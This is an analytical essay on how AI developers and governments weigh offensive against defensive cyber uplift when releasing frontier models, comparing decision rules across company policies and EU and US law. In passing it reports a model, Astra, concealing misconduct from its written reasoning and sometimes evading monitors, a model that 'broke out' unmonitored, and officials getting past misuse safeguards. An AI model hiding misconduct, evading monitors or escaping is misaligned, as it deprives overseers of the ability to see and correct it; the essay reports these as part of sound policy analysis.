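The security researcher Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that holding powerful models back makes people less safe, because defenders outnumber attackers and have far more computing power. Defenders also control the software under attack and can check it with AI before publishing it. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organization, so a better model helps them less than it helps defenders.

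Saxe expects attackers to avoid hosted models, where the developer can monitor and block them, and to prefer open-weight models that they can retrain for attacks. If so, general release with safeguards does little damage, and closed models should be widely available. However, the hackers behind the GTG-1002 espionage campaign used a hosted model. The ordinary damage from general release is still worth estimating. If it were 2 instead of 6 in the running example, general release would score 9 under netting, compared with 3.9 for early access, and would stay ahead until the multiplier for catastrophe passed about 6.7.

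The number of defenders matters less than Saxe suggests. A million companies with access to a repair tool are no safer if they don't install the repairs, and AI has so far done more to speed up finding and writing patches than installing them. The claim about skilled attackers also leaves out amateurs, who have the most to gain from a model that supplies skills they lack. In the study by Murray and colleagues, the losses amateurs cause to society rose the most.

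Saxe would go further and have American laboratories release stronger open weights, mainly out of fear that China could gain indirect control over companies' systems if Chinese laboratories supply most of the open models that run on their servers. Saxe considers this worse than the extra help to attackers. The concern has little to do with offensive or defensive uplift, so a developer who wanted to include it would need another entry in the calculation, with its own probability and loss. That entry could go under Commey's general term for benefits, but not in either uplift estimate.

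The R Street Institute supports wide access for a different reason. It argues that selecting partners favors large, well-known companies, and it doubts that selection keeps attackers from getting the capability. It cites tests by Aisle, a security startup, in which all eight open-weight models tested spotted a FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview had found. One used 3.6 billion parameters at a time, very few by current standards.

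However, Aisle gave the models the relevant code. Recognizing a flaw in a short passage is much easier than finding it in an operating system and then building a working exploit. The test suggests that attackers who already know roughly where to look need less help than the headlines about Mythos Preview implied. It doesn't show that small models can replace Mythos Preview, so it weakens the game's assumption about substitutes but doesn't overturn it.

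### October and Lambert's second thoughts

A few weeks before his October reassessment, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He expected more security incidents but no sudden change in the level of danger. GLM-5.3 seemed to support this, because little had visibly gone wrong more than a month after its release. He compared this with warnings from April that a leak would be a disaster.

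A wave of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities followed, which some people called "Black October". It included a vulnerability known as PHP2Shell and others in GitLab, a platform that programmers use to store and share code. Companies that respond to break-ins were under strain. Hackers were also suspected of stealing billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, though Lambert cautions that cryptocurrency thefts have a long history and are a poor indicator of new harm.

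At the end of the month, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it. He conceded that he should have defined "fine" and given more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability. He now expects companies to be forced into expensive changes in how they work with software. He thinks the disruption has so far mostly affected those who run large digital products, while public infrastructure still works, but he acknowledges that this could change.

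The October disclosures are ambiguous evidence about net benefit. The number of disclosures rises when defenders search harder, but also when companies discover flaws only after attackers have used them. A disclosure usually comes with a fix, which protects those who install it but helps attackers find those who haven't. To judge whether the month was good for defenders, an analyst would need to know how many flaws attackers exploited, how much damage they did, and how much they would have done without AI.

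The months after GLM-5.3's release mainly help rule out extreme forecasts. Society was not crippled within weeks, as some views of an open model of this strength would predict, but the events of October suggest that the model did make a noticeable difference. No one has separated the losses caused by AI from the rest, so forecasts of $1 billion and $20 billion in added damage a year could both fit the evidence.

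Quiet months say almost nothing about rare catastrophes. Suppose an official thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100. After a full year without a catastrophe, the probability of the higher figure falls only from 50 percent to

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.999) ≈ 49.8 percent

Under netting, that official's expected yearly loss from catastrophe would still be about $5.5 billion. "The world was fine" is therefore a reasonable point about ordinary damage, but almost no reason to change a decision based on the risk of catastrophe.

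### Anthropic's November pause

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which automatically check requests and answers for abuse. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. Anthropic separately decided to postpone training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the training delay.

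The pause suggests that a developer can't assume safeguards will work as well on the next model as on the last. A classifier that stops 62 percent of misuse on one model (Commey's illustrative figure) may stop much less on a stronger one, because the stronger model can do more with requests that look harmless. Ordinary damage from general release then rises even if the safeguards haven't changed.

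It doesn't show how Anthropic weighed the two sides. A developer could pause because its estimate of added harm had risen above the benefit, the chance of catastrophe had crossed a limit, or its safeguards had failed a test that didn't consider benefits. In the running example, a month of early access in place of general release costs about $0.09 billion under netting, but is worth almost $0.6 billion if catastrophe counts tenfold. Outsiders would see the same choice either way, and they can't tell whether the delay was worthwhile without records of who had access, how quickly they deployed fixes, and which attacks those fixes stopped.

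## Which rules developers' policies follow

A single pause or release can fit several rules, but the largest developers also publish policies on how they decide. To identify the rule in each policy, it helps to ask whether more benefit can ever justify more risk, and whether a bad enough tail risk can bar release regardless of the benefit. Anthropic's policy changed on both points in February 2026. OpenAI's published test leaves out benefits but doesn't state how much risk is too much.

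### Anthropic's move from a limit to a weighing

Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept risks "below acceptable levels". According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the policy's first version onward Anthropic defined levels of capability, set safeguards for each, and committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time.

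Read literally, this is a limit on risk. If the acceptable chance of catastrophe were 1 in 5,000 a year, general release in the running example would exceed the limit however much harm it prevented. So the answer to the first question was no and to the second yes, although "acceptable" had no number attached, so Anthropic could decide where the limit was.

Version 3 replaced the limit with a judgment about benefits. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, begins with the aim of ensuring that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs", which is close to a definition of netting. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and in each one it must explain whether, and if so why, it believes the risks "are justified by corresponding benefits". Under this wording, a release that would fail if it prevented $12 billion of harm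 could pass if it prevented $50 billion. In most circumstances, the policy doesn't state a level of risk that would be too high whatever the benefits.

The policy doesn't include an exchange rate. In the running example, an executive who counts catastrophic losses at face value would get a score of 5 and find general release justified, while one who counts them tenfold would get −4 and find it unjustified. Both could fully comply with version 3.4. Calling Anthropic's rule compensatory is therefore a fair reading of the text, but calling it netting in the strict sense is an inference.

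A release can also be "justified" without being the best option. With catastrophic losses counted fivefold, general release scores $1 billion a year and early access for defenders scores $3.5 billion. The benefits of general release would justify it, even though it would be worse than early access by $2.5 billion. Anthropic can make the required determination without comparing a release with a narrower one.

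An appendix to the policy keeps something like the old limit for when Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. "Highly capable" means able to replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost, or to help set off a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Anthropic would then require "a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" and would delay development and deployment until it had one, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. This test doesn't consider benefits, which Anthropic weighs against risks only when it isn't far ahead.

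Because the reports cover all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models and assess overall risk, they could reveal small risks adding up to a large one, which judging each release separately might miss. But they don't accompany each release. When Anthropic deploys a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy doesn't require the analysis to cover benefits. A model can therefore be on sale for months before the company publicly explains why its benefits justify its risks.

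### Which benefits count, and where cyberattacks fit

Anthropic doesn't define "corresponding benefits". Defensive uplift could count, but the policy doesn't mention it or explain how to measure it. The policy gives detailed instructions only for cases where the company argues that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models. Anthropic must then describe the benefits of keeping its models available or advancing the frontier, including considerations related to its mission and its ability to contribute to safety research and policy.

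Those last items are less direct than prevented harm, such as an attack that fails because a hospital patched a flaw. Anthropic may do useful research or influence a law by staying at the frontier, but estimating the harm this prevents takes a long chain of guesses. Suppose an analyst adds $5 billion a year for such influence to the version of general release with a 1-in-100 chance of catastrophe. Its score rises from −4 to +1, and no outsider could check the figure that changed the verdict. The figure also grows with the company's importance, which gives Anthropic a reason to estimate it generously.

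Cyberattacks are missing from the part of the policy where they would matter most. Version 3.4 lists four capability thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones
- AI systems that could sabotage high-stakes work, such as the training of their successors
- automating research in key fields, above all AI itself

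Every Risk Report must cover these four and may cover others. The policy concerns only catastrophic risk. Anthropic's examples are existential threats and the fundamental destabilization of global systems. A continent-wide blackout might qualify, but theft and extortion totaling $6 billion a year wouldn't.

The August 2026 Risk Report fits this list. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the report, describes three threat models: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review for security specialists, counts four because it treats known and novel weapons separately. Two of the four risk ratings got worse, though neither went above "low". Misalignment rose from "very low" to "low", and the rating for known weapons worsened after Anthropic disclosed that a gap in its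 misuse classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

A rating of "low" is hard to weigh against benefits. Someone could reasonably call a yearly chance of losing a trillion dollars low at either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, but the expected cost is $1 billion in the first case and $10 million in the second. If catastrophic losses count tenfold, the first outweighs the $6 billion of other net benefits from general release, and the second barely affects them.

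The Responsible Scaling Policy, the most developed public system for weighing an AI company's risks against its benefits, therefore has no threshold for the kind of model in the running example. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders first and blocked some of Fable 5's abilities, but neither decision required crossing one of these four thresholds. Anthropic may well have weighed offensive and defensive uplift in those decisions, but the policy doesn't describe a method for doing so.

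### Anthropic's reasons and what they leave open

Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on what all developers do, and if one paused while the rest continued, those with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI development proceeds. The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) also wanted the new version to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

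A hypothetical case shows when the first argument works. A careful developer's model adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of catastrophe, and a careless rival's adds 10 in 10,000. If the careful developer withdraws its model and nothing else changes, the total falls from 11 to 10 in 10,000. But its customers may switch to the rival, giving it more users and more money for its next model. If that raises the rival's contribution by more than a tenth, the withdrawal increases the total risk.

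Whether it would is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies by type of risk. A bank that loses access to one model will buy another, but a developer that withholds dangerous weights doesn't push anyone toward a rival in the same way. Anthropic's argument therefore applies better to a company-wide pause than to the choice between early access and general release, where the careful developer stays in business either way.

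Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". One objection is that it withdrew its promise to stop before the pressure arrived, which is when such a promise is most valuable. If every developer reserves the right to continue when others continue, each can point to the rest, and nobody has to stop first. The reply is that a promise the company would break under pressure is worth little anyway, and that an honest account of the risks gives governments better grounds to act. That reply is reasonable if governments do act, but if they don't, the world will have a report on the risks in place of a limit.

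The policy includes two partial safeguards. Anthropic must acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its own contribution looks small next to everyone else's. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, though this doesn't commit it to doing so. Its November halt to general releases shows that it can still act cautiously without a binding limit.

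### OpenAI's test of sufficient safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is closer to Anthropic's old rule. It covers three kinds of dangerous ability, including cybersecurity, and sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities automatically. It reaches "Critical" if it can build working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

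OpenAI requires a High model to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before release, and a Critical model to have them during development too. Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In the running example, this test would apply to the trillion-dollar catastrophe, and OpenAI's other policies would apply to the $6 billion of ordinary damage.

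OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, judges whether the safeguards are good enough. The framework lists four things for it to consider:

1. how capable the model is
2. what severe harm it could lead to
3. how well the safeguards work
4. how much risk other companies' models already pose

The list doesn't include benefits, so raising the harm prevented by general release from $12 billion to $500 billion would change none of its four items. On the written criteria, the answer to the first question is therefore no. The answer to the second is yes, because a risk that safeguards can't sufficiently reduce bars the release.

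The group considers disruption only at a later stage, when it must try to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still mitigating risks of severe harm". This resembles the limit version of lexical priority. If two sets of safeguards both pass, the group should prefer the one that obstructs defenders less. But the framework doesn't put a number on "sufficiently", so it is compatible with both a limit of 1 in 500, which general release passes, and a limit of 1 in 5,000, which it fails.

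In its framework, OpenAI describes the danger of a High model as upsetting "the current cyberoffense-cyberdefense balance". OpenAI concludes that it has a duty to contribute to better cyberdefense policies and tools in addition to the safeguards, and this contribution doesn't allow weaker safeguards. Someone could still argue that defensive uplift should count, because a model that helped both sides equally might leave the balance unchanged.

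OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, can still reach a different result from the committee, because leadership makes all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks". The framework gives no criterion for accepting those risks, so an executive could weigh benefits at that point without breaking any rule. The text therefore supports calling the committee's test a limit, but it doesn't show that the company as a whole follows one.

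### How OpenAI applied its test to Astra

The first model to reach the Critical level tested this wording. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out critical abilities in a coming model called Astra. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of such a model until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

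OpenAI slowed training but didn't stop it. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for models the company meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, restarting it on August 28, and continued smaller-scale training and tests in the meantime. Whether this met the instruction depends on when the instruction took effect. In August OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out the Critical level. On September 1, after tightening its controls, it confirmed that Astra had reached that level.

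OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed this and concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". OpenAI made the model public two days later. It had expected to update its framework before any model became this capable, and had announced a rewrite in August, but it judged Astra by the existing threshold and test.

The published evidence is almost entirely about safeguards. In a test of attempts to trick the model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got past the model's own refusals fell almost fivefold, from 41 to 8.5 percent. Astra is also far better at attacking. It scored 100 percent on a benchmark of exploit writing, and on a newer set of 20 browser flaws it found and used two that nobody had known about. If one successful trick on Astra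 does more than five times the harm of one on Sol, better refusals alone don't lower the total harm. OpenAI also has classifiers that check requests and answers, so the true reduction may be much larger, but it published no estimate of the remaining chance of severe harm.

OpenAI expected its safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch, and warned that they might slow or stop legitimate defensive work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) likewise reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing vulnerabilities. A small group of testers would get the advanced abilities first, followed by approved defenders. OpenAI treated the lost defensive work as something to reduce later and didn't weigh it against the attacks prevented. This is how a developer would act if limiting severe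 harm came first.

Among safety results, though, OpenAI did let good ones make up for bad ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists seven findings about the release, most of them improvements. For example, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But one finding was a deterioration. Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal misconduct in its written reasoning, and it sometimes succeeded in evading the monitors when researchers told it to. OpenAI disclosed this finding and released Astra, pointing to its better behavior overall. If each safety measure had had a separate threshold, the finding could have blocked the release.

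On November 18, OpenAI described its wider system in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model passes through research, internal use and public release, with a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or cancel the release. Isolation and monitoring matter most in the research stage, while the model's own behavior matters more once many people use it.

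OpenAI also lists Daybreak, its program for approved defenders, among the protections that narrow attackers' access. Such a program both hinders attackers and helps defenders, but OpenAI's account of its safeguards includes only the first effect. In its October policy paper on a temporary "defender's window", OpenAI urges governments and laboratories to put advanced AI into defenders' hands. The company clearly values defensive uplift, but doesn't use it in its release test.

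OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for models that European law covers, operates alongside the Preparedness Framework, and the two may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured arguments about risk before a company continues any relevant frontier training run. OpenAI regards full safety cases as an aspiration for now. They would improve the evidence about added harm but would not provide a way to compare it with harm prevented.

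### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also defines its threshold by harm. In version 3, published in September 2025, a model reaches the critical level for cyberattacks if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Before releasing such a model, the company has to judge that the model's safety case is adequate. Like netting, the threshold uses expected harm, but it counts only the harm added by helping attackers. The policy is most naturally read as a ceiling on risk, enforced by internal review.

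Meta comes closer to putting both sides in one process. The second version of its framework records a model's anticipated benefits early on, but the deployment decision depends on residual risk, the risk left after safeguards. If the recorded benefits don't affect that decision, Meta's rule is a limit, and the benefits only help determine which projects are worth starting. If executives also consider the benefits when deciding how much residual risk to tolerate, the rule is compensatory. Knowing that a company records benefits is therefore not enough to identify its rule without also knowing at which step it uses them.

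### When a rival has already released a similar model

Several policies change if another company acts first. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protections, and judges that lowering them "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

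Anthropic's conditions are more procedural than substantive. If the industry's total risk is already high and Anthropic decides to proceed partly because rivals pose similar risks, it must report how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, how the comparison affected its decision, the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to get governments to act. If the argument about rivals plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Normally the chief executive and one designated officer approve it. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 was vaguer, saying that adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones.

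Such clauses change the baseline, which nearly every rule uses. Suppose a careless rival publishes a model much like the one in the running example. Attackers and defenders then already have most of its abilities, so the developer's own release adds less harm and prevents less. The invented figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| Release option | Harm prevented | Ordinary damage added | Added yearly chance of catastrophe |
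|---|---|---|---|
| General release, before the rival | 12 | 6 | 1 in 1,000 |
| General release, after the rival | 4 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Defenders first, before the rival | 5 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Defenders first, after the rival | 1.7 | 0.2 | 1 in 100,000 |

The developer can now apply each rule twice.

| Rule | Choice before the rival's release | Choice after it |
|---|---|---|
| Netting | General release | General release |
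| Catastrophic losses counted tenfold | Defenders first | General release |
| Maximin | Withhold | General release |
| Limit of 1 in 5,000 on the added chance | Defenders first | General release |
| Separate thresholds, as set earlier | Defenders first | General release |
| Strict priority to the lowest chance | Withhold | Withhold |

Five of the six rules now lead to general release, including three that had led to early access. The rules' standards haven't changed, but one careless company has in effect determined the release policy of everyone who measures risk relative to the market. Only strict priority still rules out general release, because it increases the chance of catastrophe by some amount.

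Measuring total risk doesn't solve this. If the rival's model alone carries a 20-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe, total risk is already ten times a limit of 1 in 5,000, and a developer can't meet the limit even by withholding its own model. The developer then has no acceptable option and needs another way to choose. Anthropic's reasoning about the ecosystem as a whole starts from this difficulty.

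OpenAI's conditions would restrain the developer somewhat. General release would raise the total chance from 20 to 21 in 10,000, and the company would have to decide whether that 5 percent increase is "meaningful". If it is not, the requirement to stay more protective than the rival would still let the company weaken its safeguards considerably. For example, if the rival's safeguards stop 20 percent of misuse and OpenAI's stop 90 percent, OpenAI could drop to 50 percent and remain more protective.

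Anthropic's version also allows mismatched baselines, because it requires a comparison with rivals for risks but not for benefits. After the rival's release, using the same baseline for both gives general release a score of 4 − 1 − 0.1 = 2.9. If the harm prevented is instead measured as though the rival didn't exist, the score rises to 12 − 1 − 0.1 = 10.9.

OpenAI also mixes baselines, but for a better reason. When deciding which dangers to track, it asks whether a harm was already achievable with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. When judging safeguards, it considers other companies' current models. The first baseline keeps a danger on the list even after every company's models pose it, while the second lets OpenAI require less protection once they do.

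### How much the companies leave to their own judgment

Release decisions depend on the phrases "sufficiently minimize", "justified by corresponding benefits" and "a strong argument". Two careful people could apply any of them to the same evidence and disagree. Anthropic acknowledges this, warning that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. It would prefer outside bodies to decide which companies must make such arguments and whether the arguments are adequate.

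*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the independent 2025 assessment that called for numerical limits, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from other dangerous industries. No company scored above 35 percent, and missing numerical risk tolerances were among the most common gaps. The scores predate Anthropic's rewrite of its framework, which made its reporting duties more detailed and its release criterion less strict, so a new score could be higher or lower.

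Each company makes the final decision itself. At OpenAI, leadership can act without the Safety Advisory Group, and the board may reverse leadership's decision. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information an outside researcher would need, or when the Trust asks for one. The reviewers may publish their disagreements but can't stop a release. Under the policy, a separate yearly review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures but doesn't assess whether the outcomes were good.

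Disclosure makes up for part of this. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi says he was skeptical of these reports but changed his mind because the August one revealed a good deal that the company didn't have to reveal, some of it alarming. Outsiders learned about the eleven-month classifier gap from Anthropic. Under a strict limit with no reporting, they might have kept believing that the safeguards worked.

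A strict limit also doesn't help when a company misjudges the model it applies to. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that, according to the chief scientist, nobody was monitoring the model that broke out because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. All rules that start from a capability threshold share this weakness, since a model assessed as below the threshold gets lighter treatment even if its actual capabilities exceed it.

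The table separates what each policy provides from the rule it seems to imply. The middle column is an interpretation, and it is least certain for Google DeepMind and Meta.

| Policy | Implied rule | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Limit on risk, with no number | Risks must stay "below acceptable levels" |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, in general | Compensatory, with no stated exchange rate | Risks must be "justified by corresponding benefits" |
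| Anthropic, version 3.4, with a clear lead in highly capable AI | Limit on catastrophic risk | Delay until there is "a strong argument" that the risk is contained |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Limit on severe harm, then least disruption | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk; benefits are not among the listed grounds |
| OpenAI, after a rival's unsafe release | Looser limit, set partly by the rival | Safeguards may fall if overall risk doesn't "meaningfully increase" |
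| Google DeepMind, version 3 | Ceiling on added harm | Threshold based on severe expected harm, followed by review of a safety case |
| Meta, version 2 | Limit on residual risk, unless benefits return at the final decision | Benefits recorded early; deployment turns on the risk that remains |

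## Which rules governments follow

A company can change its own release policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026, but not the law. However, few public rules specify how much risk is acceptable. European law requires developers to keep the largest risks at an acceptable level, but lets them propose that level. American rules mostly require disclosure or offer voluntary testing, although in June 2026 the federal government cut off foreign access to two models for almost three weeks. Governments weigh offense against defense more openly in two older fields, secret software flaws and research on dangerous pathogens.

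### Acceptable risk in European law

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so benefits aren't part of the definition. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are harms to health, safety, security or society that such models could spread on a large scale. The Act doesn't specify how much systemic risk is acceptable.

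The *Code of Practice* (2025) contains a more detailed test. It was published by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Code is voluntary, and developers may show compliance in other ways. When it came out, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety chapter the clearest account yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

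Under the Code, each developer defines measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and explains how it will use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that attackers get around. It may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, restrict access or keep the model off the market.

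A bad enough tail risk can therefore bar a release, but the developer proposes the limit. As under OpenAI's framework, general release in the running example could fall within one developer's limit but exceed another's. Both developers could comply with the Code if they justified their criteria. Neither has to give its estimate as a number, because the Code also allows scores such as "moderate". METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, offers companies a template framework based mainly on the Code.

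The Code doesn't require a developer to consider benefits when judging whether a risk is acceptable. The developer's report to the AI Office must justify the risk and describe the conditions under which the justification would fail, but needn't describe any benefit. The Code doesn't expressly forbid tolerating more risk from a more useful model, but the developer would still have to explain why its criteria kept the risk acceptable, which is hard to do by pointing to an unrelated benefit.

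Defensive uplift can count in a narrower way. The Code's examples of safety measures include giving vetted users access first and offering tools that help other people reduce the risks. An appendix also lists the balance between offense and defense as a possible source of systemic risk. A developer could therefore argue that fixes to power-grid software make a blackout less likely, but not that preventing $12 billion of theft does.

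Benefits also affect the choice of safeguards. The Code encourages safeguards that target a danger precisely, for example by reducing biological risks without unduly weakening a model's medical abilities. OpenAI similarly instructs its safety committee to recommend the least disruptive measures that still limit severe harm.

The Code mentions the precautionary principle, but only to say that developers should extrapolate from current trends to identify risks when the data are too poor for a full assessment. They don't have to plan for the worst case or prove that a release is safe.

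The Code exempts a model from its security rules if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, presumably because stealing the weaker model would give attackers little they couldn't already get. This exemption covers more closed models as open ones improve.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can request information, get access to models and have them recalled, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

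A developer that follows the Code has to submit its report by the time the model goes on the market, but it doesn't have to wait for approval, so these powers don't amount to a licensing system. If the Commission objects after release, it can have a hosted model withdrawn, but it can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded. The developer's own judgment before release therefore matters most for open weights.

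The Commission might have to consider defensive benefits when deciding whether to recall a model, because EU law requires its measures to be proportionate. Hospitals that use the model to find flaws in their systems could argue that tighter safeguards would reduce the risk while harming them less than a recall would. This argument would affect which remedy the Commission chose, but not the Code's test of acceptable risk.

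### American guidance on added risk

The most detailed American guidance is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from NIST, the federal standards agency. It is voluntary, and the latest version is a second draft from January 2025. It covers only marginal risk and advises developers to compare a model with the tools attackers already have, including other models.

An appendix on cyberattacks shows how to estimate that risk. If a model automates a task that takes 20 percent of an attacker's time, each attack takes 80 percent as long as before. The attacker can then make 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many attempts, so the added harm is 25 percent of existing losses. If existing losses are $24 billion a year, the added harm is $6 billion, which is the figure the running example uses for ordinary damage from general release. NIST warns that the true effect could be smaller, because the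 additional targets may be harder to attack, or larger, because attacks that take less time may attract more criminals.

For rare disasters, the draft suggests multiplying the damage by the increase in its probability, as netting does.

The draft has no matching formula for prevented harm. An analyst could apply the same arithmetic to defenders who fix each flaw in a fifth less time, which lets them fix 25 percent more flaws. If their current work prevents $48 billion of damage a year, the extra fixes would prevent another $12 billion, but nobody can observe how much damage they currently prevent. NIST writes that whether defensive uses can offset offensive ones needs further study.

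The draft still allows benefits to justify risk. It advises developers to consider the costs and benefits of safeguards, and NIST lists "increases in expected benefits" among the things that can change how much risk an organization tolerates. A developer following this advice could approve general release because it would prevent $50 billion of harm instead of $12 billion. The draft recommends a larger safety margin for severe or uncertain risks, but it doesn't name a risk that would be too high regardless of the benefits. It says a developer that can't manage the risk adequately should consider changing or delaying the release.

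For chemistry and biology, NIST adjusts access according to an ability's legitimate uses and its potential for misuse. Abilities with many legitimate uses and some potential for misuse may need only identity checks and monitoring. Those with important uses but serious dangers, such as help with laboratory work, may also require proof that the user belongs to a recognized institution. Abilities that are mostly harmful, such as help with spreading a pathogen, may need very tight restrictions. This approach avoids measuring vaccines and deaths in a single unit, but someone still has to decide which category each ability belongs in.

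The federal government considered open weights separately. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency, published a report that measured both their added risks and their added benefits against the same baseline of closed models and existing technology. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government gather evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew.

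President Biden had commissioned that report in an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Trump's AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged open models and left developers to decide between open and closed release. Testing continued under voluntary agreements. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates companies' models before release, mainly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The agreements produce evidence about offensive uplift but don't set a rule for weighing it against defensive uplift.

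### Early access and an export ban

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register). The order gave agencies 60 days to set up classified tests of models' cyber abilities, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which both spies on foreign computers and helps secure American ones, decides which models are capable enough for the order to cover.

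Developers can then volunteer to give the government early access. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, explains that the government gets a model up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners, who get it early to help secure critical infrastructure. Under the order, defensive uplift therefore affects who gets a model first, but not whether the public should get it.

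The government's turn delays other defenders' access. In the running example, early access is worth $3.9 billion a year, so waiting the full 30 days costs about $0.3 billion. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, which would have cost almost $1 billion. The delay may still be worthwhile if the agencies find a serious danger or use the time to fix flaws in systems that many people depend on.

Trump's executive order doesn't give the government power to stop a model's release. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) quotes a clause under which nothing in the section on new models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

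Ten days later, the Commerce Department nonetheless used export law to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models Anthropic had just released. Chow (2026) reports in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that officials had found ways around the safeguards and that the order forced Anthropic to shut the models down. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Egan (2026), a former government lawyer, treats the controls as unprecedented. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) report in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* that by July 1 Commerce had given permission to restore access.

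The reported reason fits several rules. If the bypass raised the yearly chance of catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, general release would score −4, so netting alone would justify a halt, as would a limit on probability. Lifting the ban is equally ambiguous, because officials could have decided that the risk had fallen or that the lost benefits were too large.

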